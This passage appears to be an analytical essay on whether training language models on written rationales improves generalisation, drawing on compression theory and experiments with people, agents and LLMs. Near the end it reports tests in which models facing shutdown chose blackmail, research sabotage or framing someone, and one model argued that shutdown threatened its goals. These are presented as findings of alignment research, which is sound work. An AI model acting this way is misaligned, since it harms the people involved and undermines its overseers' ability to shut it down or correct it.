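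If the writer of a rationale already knows the answer, the rationale can move bits out of the answer without reducing the total. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, trained language models to predict dementia within five years from health records. Another model had written the training rationales after seeing the outcomes. The score was how often a trained model would rate a person who developed dementia as being at higher risk than one who did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Over many training settings, models that learned only the labels averaged 0.734, and those that learned to write a rationale before the label averaged 0.604.

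The rationales, which a clinical expert had judged accurate, may do little to narrow down the answer because the risk factors they cite can also be common among people who never develop dementia. The label was easy to predict from the rationale in training, because the rationale had been written with knowledge of the label, but in use the model had to write the rationale without knowing the outcome and then rely on it. When Su and colleagues put the label before the same rationale, the score rose from 0.738 to 0.814 in one model and from 0.676 to 0.788 in another, slightly above the scores for training on labels alone.

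### What a perfect compressor would gain

An ideal compressor would not need anyone to write the bank's rationale. If a 120-bit sentence shortens the description of the answers, then the shortest description already contains that sentence or something at least as good. Adding reasons to the training text cannot make its shortest description appreciably shorter than that of the answers alone, because a program that outputs both the rationale (R) and the answers (D) can be turned into one that outputs only the answers. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, K(D) can exceed K(R, D) by at most a small constant.

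This is a problem for the fourth premise as usually stated. Reasons can shorten the description only for a learner that would otherwise have missed a shorter one. Even without compressing the answers, reasons can help a learner choose among principles that fit those answers equally well, or learn a short solution that would otherwise be hard to find.

### Selecting one of several principles

Suppose a pretrained model already represents 1,024 principles that fit all the bank's approved answers. Naming one of them takes log2 1,024 = 10 bits. Since they all predict the training answers equally well, naming one doesn't shorten the encoding of those answers, and the whole message becomes 10 bits longer.

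The model's behaviour on new requests could still change a lot. One of the principles might be to share information as the customer would want, and another to share it only in ways that minimise the bank's risk of being sued. Both could give the same answers on all 1,000 training requests but different answers when a customer is unconscious in hospital and a sister asks whether the rent has been paid. If the rationales in the training data refer to the customer's wishes, they favour the first principle.

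Without rationales, the choice depends on the pretraining prior. If the model gives the principle about lawsuits a probability of 1/4 and the one about wishes 1/64, naming them takes 2 bits and 6 bits respectively. A learner that followed MDL would choose the one about lawsuits, but a rationale that shortened the description of the other by a few bits could change that. In an experiment from Anthropic's work on model spec midtraining, models trained on the same cheese preferences generalised differently depending on the reasons the developers gave for those preferences.

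*CoT Information* (2025) presents a theory of how much a learner gains from seeing written reasoning steps (a chain of thought, or CoT) as well as answers. The number of examples the learner needs is proportional to d divided by the CoT information. The term d reflects how many rules the learner has to choose from, and the CoT information measures how well the steps and answers together distinguish the right rule from the alternatives.

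Suppose a learner has to find the right one of 1,024 rules, and each wrong rule gives a different answer from the right one in 1% of cases. A particular wrong rule fits n random cases with probability 0.99^n, so the learner needs about 1,150 cases to be 99% sure of having eliminated them all. If each wrong rule also leads to different steps in half of all cases, 17 cases with visible steps are enough. Those 17 cases are still enough if the wrong rules never give a different answer in the kind of case the developer collected, although no number of answers alone would then eliminate them.

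This theory assumes that the steps come from the rule itself. Written reasons are less reliable evidence, because the same sentence can fit several principles and people sometimes give reasons that didn't affect their decision.

### How much one answer can reveal

To measure what a model gains from n such examples, Donoway and colleagues use the difference described earlier between the prequential code length and the finished model's loss on fresh cases. They call it the excess description length:

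EDL = Σ −log2 p(label i | input i, model trained on examples 1 to i − 1) − n × test loss.

In the example of the sixteen bank requests, the labels took three bits to send and the learner could then predict every new label, so the excess description length is three bits. The excess is zero on average for random labels, because they don't help the learner predict new ones.

Donoway and colleagues use a simple model to argue that one example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally likely, which is 10 bits of uncertainty, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain request. If the approved answer is "yes", the learner knows the rule, so a single yes/no label seems to have provided 10 bits.

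But the learner had given that "yes" a probability of only 1/1,024, so encoding it took 10 bits. The answer would nearly always have been "no", which eliminates just one of the 1,024 rules. Averaged over both outcomes, the label provides only about 0.011 bits of information about the rule. A label can never provide more information on average than its own entropy, so Donoway and colleagues overstate what is possible when they suggest that a low-entropy label can share as much as log2 m bits with a choice among m rules. The limit for a yes/no answer is one bit, so even with perfectly chosen requests, a learner needs ten such answers to identify one of 1,024 equally likely rules.

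A written rationale does not have this limit, because there are far more than two possible rationales. One sentence can carry the 10 bits needed to identify the principle. This seems to be the best argument for the fourth premise, at least when a pretrained model already has the principle among its candidates.

The model's improvement is a separate quantity from the 10 bits and can be much larger. If the candidate principles split evenly on one new request in five, knowing the right one saves an average of 0.2 bits per request, or 2,000 bits over 10,000 requests. Donoway and colleagues suggest that this is why a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a lot when the examples only have to indicate which of its existing abilities to use.

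In experiments from a companion paper, first teaching a model multiplication reduced the information it needed in later fine-tuning by a factor of about 10 to 100. This shows that earlier training can make later examples much more effective, but it doesn't show that reading about a value does the same.

### Averages that hide rare cases

The excess description length depends on average performance, so it can understate the benefit of a good reason. If learning a rule lowers the loss by Δ bits on a fraction π of cases, it lowers the average loss by πΔ. Suppose a rationale teaches the bank's assistant how to treat court-appointed guardians, who make one request in a thousand, and lowers the loss by one bit on each of those requests. The average loss falls by only 0.001 bits per request, which a developer might hardly notice even though the assistant now handles guardians correctly. Similarly,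 a reason that helps a model with the staged ethical dilemmas developers use to test its values might barely change the average if such situations are rare in ordinary use.

Rare kinds of case also take a long time to collect. In another simple model from Donoway and colleagues, a task consists of K equally common concepts, and the learner has to see each one at least once. If the concepts are 100 kinds of exception, the learner needs an average of 519 examples to see them all. A principle that covers all 100 could make most of those examples unnecessary, if the learner can apply it to kinds of exception it hasn't seen.

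Measuring such savings in written responses is harder, because fine-tuning also teaches a model how its responses should look. A model quickly learns that each response begins with a paragraph of reasons, and this alone makes the loss fall sharply. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that give the answer. Otherwise a developer could conclude that a model understands the reasons better when it has only learned to include them.

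### A short solution that is hard to find

Sometimes gradient descent cannot find the right rule even though the rule is short and the answers are enough to identify it. Parity is the standard example. Suppose the right answer to a request depends on whether an odd number of sixteen particular facts hold, and the learner sees thirty facts without knowing which sixteen matter. Specifying the sixteen takes log2 C(30, 16), or about 27 bits.

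A few dozen examples are usually enough to identify the sixteen facts. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) notes that Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, needs examples only in proportion to the number of facts. It compares examples with one another, whereas ordinary gradient training averages the corrections from many examples, and for parity that average contains almost no useful signal. A learner that has found fifteen of the sixteen facts still gets only half the answers right, the same as one that has found none. The paper proves that, for long inputs, methods relying on such averages cannot do appreciably better than chance with any practical number of examples and updates.

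Intermediate steps remove this obstacle. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, arranged the sixteen facts in eight pairs and gave the learner the parity of each pair. They then combined the eight results into four, then two, then the final answer. Each step depends on only two earlier values, so the learner can find the right two for one step without solving the rest.

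After the network had learned from the full set of steps, Huang and colleagues removed the steps in stages. They hid the eight lowest, then the next four, then the last two before the answer, and trained the network further each time. By the end, it answered new cases from the thirty facts alone with 100% accuracy, and each layer computed one level of the calculation.

The steps helped without shortening the rule, which still takes 27 bits. Describing which facts are paired could take up to 36 more. A learner may therefore need a longer description on the way to a short solution. The network's designers did give it some help by deciding in advance which layer would handle which level and which earlier values each step could use.

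One could object that 27 bits is the wrong measure, because it comes from a code that suits mathematicians better than networks. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) offers some support for this objection. It derives an upper bound on a transformer's test error from the size of the weights and how precisely they must be specified. For parity, the bound grows exponentially with input length when the network has to answer at once, but only linearly when it can write out steps. The steps may therefore shorten the solution when it is measured in the network's own code. The result assumes an idealised learner that seeks small weights and solutions that tolerate noise, so it does not show what gradient descent does.

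Parity is also an extreme case, because getting most of the rule right brings no improvement. Values are probably different, since a model with only a vague idea of consideration already predicts some approved answers better than chance, and gradient descent can improve it gradually from there. Reasons could still help with answers that depend on several judgements in a row, such as what the customer wants, whether somebody is pressuring them, and whether the caller is who they claim to be.

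### Learners with limited computation

Real learners cannot search every possible program, so Finzi and colleagues built a theory of information that considers only programs that finish within a time limit T. From these, they take the program that gives the shortest two-part description of the data. The length of that program, which is the model part of the description, is the data's epiplexity, and the remaining bits are its time-bounded entropy.

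A pseudorandom generator shows how much the time limit can matter. It might turn a 128-bit seed into a million bits that no practical test can distinguish from coin tosses. A learner with unlimited time could describe those bits with the seed and a short program, but to a learner with limited time they are noise, with almost no structure to learn.

The same distinction resolves the objection that an ideal compressor gains nothing from written reasons. An unlimited learner could work out any rationale that follows from the approved answers and common knowledge. A limited learner may not have the time, so it can still benefit from reading the rationale, even though the text contains no new information in the classical sense.

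Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on a row of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so naming one takes 8 bits, but the rule they chose produces complicated patterns. Some models had to predict a much later state directly, while others wrote out the states in between. With little computation, writing out the states gave worse results. Above a certain amount of computation, the total description length and the epiplexity of the models that wrote out the states suddenly dropped, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. The models that predicted the later state directly had to learn a longer description of which patterns tend to appear and what happens when they collide.

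Here the intermediate steps led to a shorter model, as the fourth premise predicts, but only for models with enough computation to use them. A small model, or a short fine-tuning run, might not benefit from explanations that help a larger one.

But a shorter model is not always more useful. Finzi and colleagues also trained models on chess games in two formats. The first gave the moves and then the final position, which a model can work out by tracking the pieces. The second gave the final position first, so the model had the harder task of predicting the moves that led to it. With enough computation, the second format left more bits unpredictable and had higher epiplexity, so both parts of the description were longer. Yet after fine-tuning, models trained on the second format were equally good at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side had the advantage.

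Explanations lengthen the description, but they might help in the same way, by giving a model more to learn that it can reuse elsewhere. But Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task, because the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to that task. A model trained on long ethical explanations could learn a lot about how people argue without getting better at choosing what to do.

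## Experiments on learning from explanations, in people and in models

People often learn more from examples when they try to explain them, even if nobody checks their explanations. Psychologists call this the self-explanation effect, and it is greatest on problems that go beyond the material studied. Explaining an example to oneself adds no new information, so the benefit must come mainly from making a short solution easier to find.

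### A subtle rule about robots' feet

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, showed people pictures of eight robots, four called glorps and four called drents. Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so a rule based on body shape classified six robots correctly. Each robot's feet had a different shape, but all the glorps' feet were pointy and all the drents' were flat. A rule based on pointy or flat feet classified all eight correctly, but it was harder to notice.

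In the first experiment, 150 people studied each robot for 50 seconds. Half typed an explanation of why the robot might be a glorp or a drent, and the other half typed a description of it. A second experiment compared explaining with thinking aloud, and a third compared it with free study. In the thinking-aloud experiment, people concentrated on either two typical robots or the two exceptions to the body rule. The table shows how many people in each group later reported the foot rule.

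| Comparison task | Explainers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Describing all eight robots | 26 of 75 | 6 of 75 |
| Thinking aloud about two typical robots | 22 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| Thinking aloud about the two exceptions | 26 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| Free study | 17 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

Explainers found the rule two to four times as often, though most of them missed it. In the first experiment they were also better at classifying robots with new foot shapes, so some had learned the general idea of pointy feet and not just a list of shapes.

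Extra effort or attention doesn't explain the difference. The people who described the robots wrote for just as long and mentioned feet more often, but they named particular shapes ("triangle") where explainers used more general words. Explaining also didn't simply act as a hint that there was a rule to find. In the last two experiments everyone knew a classification test was coming, and in the free-study experiment explainers were no more likely than the others to believe that a single feature separated the two kinds of robot.

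Explaining had a cost too. In the first experiment, the people who described the robots were better at recognising the typical ones later.

The body rule has two exceptions among the eight robots, and picking them out takes log2 C(8, 2), or 4.8 bits. The foot rule has no exceptions, so it gives a shorter description only if stating it takes less than 4.8 bits more than stating the body rule. With 800 robots and the same share of exceptions, it could take about 640 bits more and still give a shorter description. The explainers looked for the exceptionless rule even though, with eight robots, it would have saved them very little.

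### When the pattern has exceptions

In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested what happens when every pattern has exceptions. They asked 240 people to learn which of ten vehicles were called Dax and which Kez. Each vehicle had its own colour and one feature suited to a hot or a cold climate, such as treads or light insulation. For half the people, climate always predicted the right name. For the other half, the experimenters swapped the climate features of one randomly chosen Dax and one randomly chosen Kez on every pass through the vehicles, so climate predicted the wrong name for two of the ten. Colour was always reliable, but using it meant memorising ten separate facts.

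When climate was unreliable, 52% of the explainers never classified all ten vehicles correctly within the limit of 15 passes, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When it was reliable, explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. In both versions, the explainers learned more about climate and less about the colours than those who thought aloud.

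An ideal compressor would have dropped the climate rule early. Storing the category of each colour takes 10 bits, however many passes there are. The climate rule needs another 4.6 bits on every pass to identify which Dax and which Kez have been swapped, because there are 25 possible pairs. By the third pass, the list of colours is the shorter description, even if stating the climate rule takes no bits.

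A second experiment found the same problem when 164 participants learned which of ten imaginary people often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted the answer, either perfectly or with two exceptions each, while names and photographs always identified the person. The comparison group expected to give explanations later, so both groups had reason to think that explanations existed. Explaining made no significant difference when the patterns were perfect. When the patterns had exceptions, explainers made more errors, mainly on the exceptions, and still did so on the fifth and last pass.

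The compression account predicts that reasons stop helping when the cases have no shared pattern. Looking for reasons harmed these learners' performance when the pattern was only partly reliable. Williams and colleagues note that ignoring exceptions can also be useful, for example when the exceptions are noise around a real pattern. That benefit was unlikely to show with the ten vehicles, because the test required learners to get every one right.

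### An exception as a cost or as a failure

In Williams and Lombrozo's subsumptive constraints account, explaining something means showing that it is an instance of a general pattern, so trying to explain pushes people to look for patterns, preferably broad ones. This has a lot in common with a preference for short descriptions. Williams and Lombrozo point out that models of category learning that favour rules with the fewest exceptions predict the result with the robots.

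The two theories treat exceptions differently. In a two-part code, an exception only adds bits, and a list of memorised cases is acceptable if it is shorter. To someone trying to explain, an exception means the explanation has failed, and a list of colours explains nothing. The theories make the same prediction about the robots, as long as the foot rule takes few enough bits to state, but different predictions about the vehicles, where people behaved more like explainers than compressors.

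Kon and Lombrozo's *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction* reports two later experiments that at first seem to separate the theories further. They used imaginary creatures that ate either flies or crabs. Snout direction always predicted diet. Habitat predicted it for six of the eight creatures, and in one version the two exceptions were newborns, so people could predict every diet from habitat and age together. If explainers only wanted perfect predictions, this easier rule should have satisfied them.

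Overall, explaining made people more likely to find the snout rule, and the kind of exception didn't significantly change this effect. But among the people who saw the newborns, the effect was not significant in either experiment, so the evidence is weak. It also doesn't count against compression, because a learner that followed MDL could well prefer the snout rule too. Both rules leave nothing to correct, and the snout rule needs one feature instead of two.

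### Agents that learned to predict explanations

AI researchers had an early success training agents with explanations, on a task much like the one with the robots. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train agents to find the odd one out among four objects. For instance, one object might be the only green one, while the other features came in pairs. During training, the agents also had to predict short explanations, such as that a choice was correct because the object had a unique colour. A program generated these explanations from the true rule. The agents received no explanations when tested.

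Agents trained with explanations solved the task more than 90% of the time in both a flat and a three-dimensional environment. Without explanations, agents stayed near chance in the three-dimensional environment. In the flat one, they learned to use the easy features, position and colour, but generally not shape or texture. The reward alone contained enough information to learn the task, so the explanations must have made the solution easier to find.

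To check whether any extra training signal would have had the same effect, the researchers also trained agents to reconstruct the images they saw, which supplies far more information than a sentence does. In the flat environment, agents trained with reconstruction but no explanations still did poorly, while agents trained with explanations but no reconstruction did well. This is a good control for the amount of extra supervision. Extra computation at test time cannot explain the improvement either, because the agents predicted explanations only during training.

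Another experiment tested whether explanations can determine which principle an agent learns when several fit the data equally well. In training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly went by colour, the simplest feature. Agents trained with explanations that mentioned only shape, or only texture, chose by that feature more than 85% of the time.

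Naming one of three features takes only 1.6 bits, and the explanations never affected the reward, yet they determined how the agents behaved in a kind of case that training had not included. This is the clearest demonstration that reasons can override a preference for the simplest feature, though Lampinen and colleagues used only three training runs per condition. The explanations were also always true and always pointed to the same feature, and a developer can't expect explanations of ethical judgements to be that consistent.

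### Why rationales help with maths and hurt elsewhere

Results for language models are more mixed. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on 18 datasets, ranging from arithmetic to judging the sentiment of reviews. For each dataset, they collected 20,000 examples, had GPT-3.5 write a rationale for every answer, and kept only the rationales that led to the right answer. They trained one copy of the model to write the rationale and then the answer, and another to write only the answer.

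Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on all four maths datasets, but lowered it on 11 of the 18 datasets overall. Accuracy fell by 9 points on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, or by 5 after the researchers searched for better training settings.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the extra text itself caused the harm by replacing the rationales in three datasets with blank tokens, matching the average rationale length in each dataset. Accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone, so the harm came from the content of the rationales, not from the format or the extra computation. None of the three was a maths dataset, so this control does not show how much of the large gain in maths came from the content of the steps and how much from more computation before the answer.

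Zhu and colleagues conclude that rationales help more on harder tasks. The gain in accuracy from rationales correlated at 0.93 with difficulty, measured by how badly the model did when trained on answers alone. Their fitted line, once a missing minus sign is restored, predicts no gain when accuracy from training on answers alone is about 84%. Some of this correlation is built in, because the gain is calculated by subtracting the same accuracy that defines difficulty. If every model trained with rationales had scored exactly 80%, the correlation would have been perfect. A separate measure of difficulty, the length of the rationales that Llama 2 wrote before fine-tuning, had a correlation of 0.71 with the gain. The length of GPT-3.5's rationales did not correlate with the gain.

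The compression account can explain some of this. Maths problems share a small number of methods, and written steps reveal them. The steps also divide a long calculation into short ones, as they did for parity. But the other tasks have shared patterns too, and rationales still hurt performance on them. The more likely reason is that 20,000 answers were already enough to teach those patterns, while the model's own rationales gave it new ways to make mistakes. Among 100 questions that only the model trained with rationales got wrong, the rationale was faulty or irrelevant in 75 and merely restated the question in 23.

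### Transfer to unseen tasks

A model can learn from rationales without writing one before each answer. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, compared several ways of training models on rationales, using 34 Chinese datasets with about 250,000 rationales. The tasks included reading comprehension and identifying a writer's stance on an issue. They trained Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights.

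Training on rationales placed before or after the answer gave worse results than training on answers alone. The only method that did better in every comparison trained the model to write the rationale and give the answer as separate tasks, weighted equally in the loss. With this method, the average score rose from 73.4 to 77.0 for the smallest model and from 88.5 to 88.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

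Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the rationales. The usual loss is an average over all tokens, so if a rationale has 40 tokens and the answer has one, the answer gets less than 3% of the weight. This is a reason for caution about the compression explanation, because the usual loss measures the length of the whole message, which is mostly rationale. A model can therefore get better at encoding answers together with their reasons while learning less about the answers. The successful method counts each bit of the answer many times, so it does not minimise the length of the message.

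In the more interesting test of generalisation, Shi and colleagues trained models on every task except one and tested them on that one. The smallest model scored 28.2 on reading comprehension when trained on answers alone and 39.4 when trained on rationales as well. The model with 7 billion weights scored 80.8 and 81.4. Across the four tasks tested this way, rationales added an average of 8.1 points for the smallest model and 1.1 for the larger one. When the same four tasks were in the training data, the gains were 4.4 and 0.3 points.

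We would expect this if rationales teach something general, but the unseen tasks also left more room for improvement. For the smallest model, rationales closed about 14% of the gap to a perfect score on the tasks it had trained on and about 13% on the unseen ones. The models answered directly in these tests, so they had no extra computation when answering. But training with rationales had exposed them to much more text, and there was no comparison with irrelevant text of the same length. The results on unseen tasks also come from single training runs.

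Other evidence on transfer is inconsistent. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reviews work in which people highlighted the words that justify an answer. Some of those studies found improvements in new domains, but another found that the highlighted words do not necessarily help with classification outside the training domain.

### How many cases one reason covers

The calculations for the bank predicted that a reason becomes more valuable as it covers more cases. None of these experiments varied how many cases a reason covered. Zhu and colleagues used 20,000 examples for every task, so the number of examples cannot explain why rationales helped with some tasks and not others, but nobody counted how many answers followed from the same reason.

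A direct test would keep the training questions and the length of the rationales fixed, and vary how many of the answers follow from a single principle. At one extreme the answers would be random, and the rationales should no longer help. Training other models on the same rationales attached to the wrong examples would show how much of any benefit comes from the extra text.

Researchers have tried something like this second comparison with explanations in a model's prompt. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that swapping explanations between the examples in a prompt usually lowered accuracy relative to explanations selected for faithfulness, and that using explanations from a different dataset lowered it consistently. The models still answered many questions correctly, and in one case swapping helped slightly. The content of an explanation therefore matters, but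 a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so we can infer little from these results about what training on mismatched reasons would do.

### Rewarding a judge for its reasons

Reward models, which learn from people's choices between answers, can also pick up shortcuts. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters. People preferred the second of two answers, partly because the first was too long. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second, but for its emoji and clear labels, without checking the length. The larger o3 made the same choice and did check the length.

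The researchers trained Qwen3 models to list their reasons and then choose an answer. Some models received a reward whenever they chose the same answer as the human judge. For the others, the reward also depended on how many of the judge's reasons appeared in the list, and it was zero if the choice was wrong. The training was otherwise the same.

Both groups learned to predict the training choices about equally well. The models rewarded for reasons did better on two separate tests of judgement, averaging 82.9 against 76.8 for the smaller model and 84.6 against 80.3 for the larger. Wang and colleagues then used the larger judges to train another model. That model scored 69.1 on creative writing when trained with the judge rewarded for reasons, and 62.0 when trained with the other judge.

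The lists of reasons suggest why. When only choices were rewarded, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When reasons were rewarded, it fell to almost zero. Two ways of judging fitted the training choices about equally well, and rewarding only choices favoured the one that required less checking. Rewarding reasons favoured the other, much as explanations about shape led the agents of Lampinen and colleagues to rely on shape.

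Both groups wrote out their reasons before choosing, so the presence of a rationale cannot explain the difference. The amount of information in the reward might explain it, because a score for matching several human reasons can carry more than the single bit in a choice between two answers. Wang and colleagues did not test an equally detailed reward that was unrelated to the right reasons. When they rewarded only the reasons, the models made choices that contradicted their own reasoning.

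The models' reasons improved mostly on the kind of data used in training. There, rewarding reasons raised agreement with human reasons from 0.25 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, while rewarding only choices lowered it to 0.21. On creative-writing examples, a new domain with different human judges, rewarding reasons mainly kept agreement from falling. It went from 0.24 to 0.25 with those rewards and to 0.17 without them.

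## Training language models on the reasons for their values

In one of Anthropic's tests, a language model reads a company's email and learns that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down. It also learns that Kyle is having an affair, which it could threaten to reveal. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 took unethical opportunities like this one 22% of the time, averaged over three kinds of staged situation: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

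To lower the rate, they had Claude generate tens of thousands of situations similar to the test, then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined the opportunity. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt. The most effective instruction was to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training and again kept only transcripts in which the assistant declined. Training on these lowered the rate to about 3%. Repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset gave similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

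Both sets contained some ethical reasoning. In an example from the first, the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival repair system because this would compromise its own integrity, but most of the response is about the rival's technical faults. In an example from the second, the assistant explains that changing performance data would mean falsifying records, objects that its managers are comparing it unfairly with another system, and plans to raise that objection through proper channels. The experiment therefore compared less ethical reasoning with more.

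A much smaller dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, worked just as well. In one example, an engineer wants automated defences on a power grid to act without waiting for human approval.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Right actions in near-copies of the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
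| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on advice also did better than the others on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour.

Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to follow Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, and drafted advice for each user. It then rewrote each draft with the relevant section of the constitution in its context. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%.

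### Six explanations of the same result

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. Compression could explain why that would help, but at least five other explanations also fit the main result.

| Explanation | Why reasons would help | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | They make a general principle the cheapest way to describe the answers | Reasons help more when one principle covers more answers |
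| Better answers | Writing out reasons leads to better judgement and clearer text | Equally good answers help as much with few stated reasons |
| Wider coverage | The text touches on more kinds of situation | More varied examples help as much without reasons |
| Shifted prior | The text changes how the model expects an AI to behave | Stories about good AIs help without any approved answers |
| Format | Models absorb knowledge best from ordinary documents | Documents work better than conversations with the same content |
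| Practised reasoning | The model learns to write out ethical reasoning before it acts | The benefit shrinks if the model has to act without writing |

*Load bearing sincerity on the motive reinforcement thesis* suggests a seventh explanation, that fine-tuning strengthens whatever motives a model infers from each example. Two datasets with identical actions could then strengthen different motives, as the compression explanation also predicts. Unlike the compression explanation, this one would not need a single motive to account for many answers.

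The fall from 15% to 3% fits most of these explanations, but it is hard to attribute to wider coverage because both datasets came from the same kind of scenario.

Coverage is a much better explanation for the success of the advice data. A narrow rule such as "decline when an email offers a way to protect your goal" describes the near-copies of the test well, but it doesn't help predict advice about a power grid. Principles about honesty and human oversight help with both. The advice therefore makes the narrow rule a poor description of the training data, as varied counterexamples did for the list of dangerous words. But coverage alone also predicts the advice data's success, and so does practised reasoning, since advising somebody on a dilemma is good practice for facing one.

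The 19% result counts against the idea that adding reasons is enough. The original answers came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, so they probably contained ethical reasons too. Rewriting them against a single document may have made them agree more closely with the same principles, so that a model that had learned those principles would need fewer bits to encode the answers. But it may also have improved their general quality. Google DeepMind researchers, who used similar methods to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of positive traits, also found that the critique and rewriting stage was the most important to get right. Rewriting the answers for general quality, without showing the rewriter the constitution, would help separate the two explanations.

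Practice at reasoning is also hard to rule out as an explanation. Before training, a model that chose blackmail often argued that shutdown would stop it from achieving its goal. After training on the advice, the model listed five options, objected to blackmail as manipulation to preserve itself, and decided to comply. It might behave better only when it writes out such an argument.

Some training helped without adding any reasons. Kutasov and colleagues took conversations in which users made harmful requests, left the requests unchanged, and added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Reinforcement learning on a mixture that included these conversations lowered misalignment slightly faster than it did with the original conversations. The broader coverage of the training data, rather than stated reasons, explains this small improvement.

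### Stories, documents and the pretraining prior

Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research less often when the AI in the test was named Claude than when it had another name. Kutasov and colleagues think that safety training had mostly covered conversations, so in unfamiliar situations with tools the model relied on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, including from science fiction in which they behave badly.

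To change those expectations, they trained a base model, which had only been pretrained, on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that behave well, and then on general chat data. Misalignment fell significantly, even though the stories were not about blackmail or the other test situations. Training on a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

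This is good evidence for a shifted prior. The compression explanation is compatible with it, since a story can reduce the number of bits needed to specify a good character, but it doesn't predict much of an effect from stories alone. A principle saves bits only when there are answers for it to describe, and here the later chat data taught the model the format of a conversation rather than any particular values.

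OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. In midtraining, a developer trains a model on extra documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well, and another on as many about AIs that chose badly. The documents also explained why the AI had avoided the alternative. They then trained both copies to reason about maths, code and similar subjects, without safety training.

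The copy trained on good examples did better on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. The two copies scored about the same on most tests in conversation, and on tests with tools neither differed reliably from a copy trained without the documents. The good examples did help on a blackmail test, one of the few exceptions.

If expectations about AIs were the main cause of good behaviour, the two copies should have differed more. The compression explanation can fit the result, because the model had no use for the documents' principles in its later training data. However, the documents described many different AIs, while Anthropic's were largely about Claude and its constitution. The later training also differed. In Anthropic's experiments, the benefit of documents about the constitution persisted through reinforcement learning, but the tasks used in that training themselves rewarded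 harmless behaviour.

### Knowing the constitution and acting on it

The format of the text also matters. Kutasov and colleagues rewrote documents about the constitution as conversations in which an assistant answers a user's questions with the document's content. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the conversations, but did only slightly better on open-ended questions about how they would behave. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas training it to state unfamiliar facts in conversation may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

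The content was nearly the same in both formats, so this result favours the format explanation. The length of the constitution's principles in English cannot explain the result, although the same principle could be easier for a model to apply after one kind of training than after another.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found a larger difference when they taught compassion for animals to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It scored 77% on their test after training on documents and 40% after training on questions and answers. But the documents supplied 5.12 million tokens to learn from, compared with 0.19 million in the answers, so format is only one possible cause. The documents' advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

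A model might also learn to recite its constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues argue against this by pointing out that, across many trained models, those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, which weakens this evidence because more text could improve recall and behaviour separately. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. This difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later production model.

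During development, Google DeepMind found that its first midtrained models could list the intended traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. In terms of description length, a model might represent a principle well and still need more bits to specify that the assistant acts on it.

### Cream cheese and two different values

An experiment about cheese provides the clearest evidence that the reasons given to a model can determine which principle it learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, before any chat training, and trained each on documents about a different specification of how a model should behave. Both specifications included a preference for cheeses such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained it by the value of affordability and the other by attachment to America. They then trained both copies on the same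 conversations about cheese.

The first copy then preferred affordable art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that read the documents but received no cheese training showed the values less strongly.

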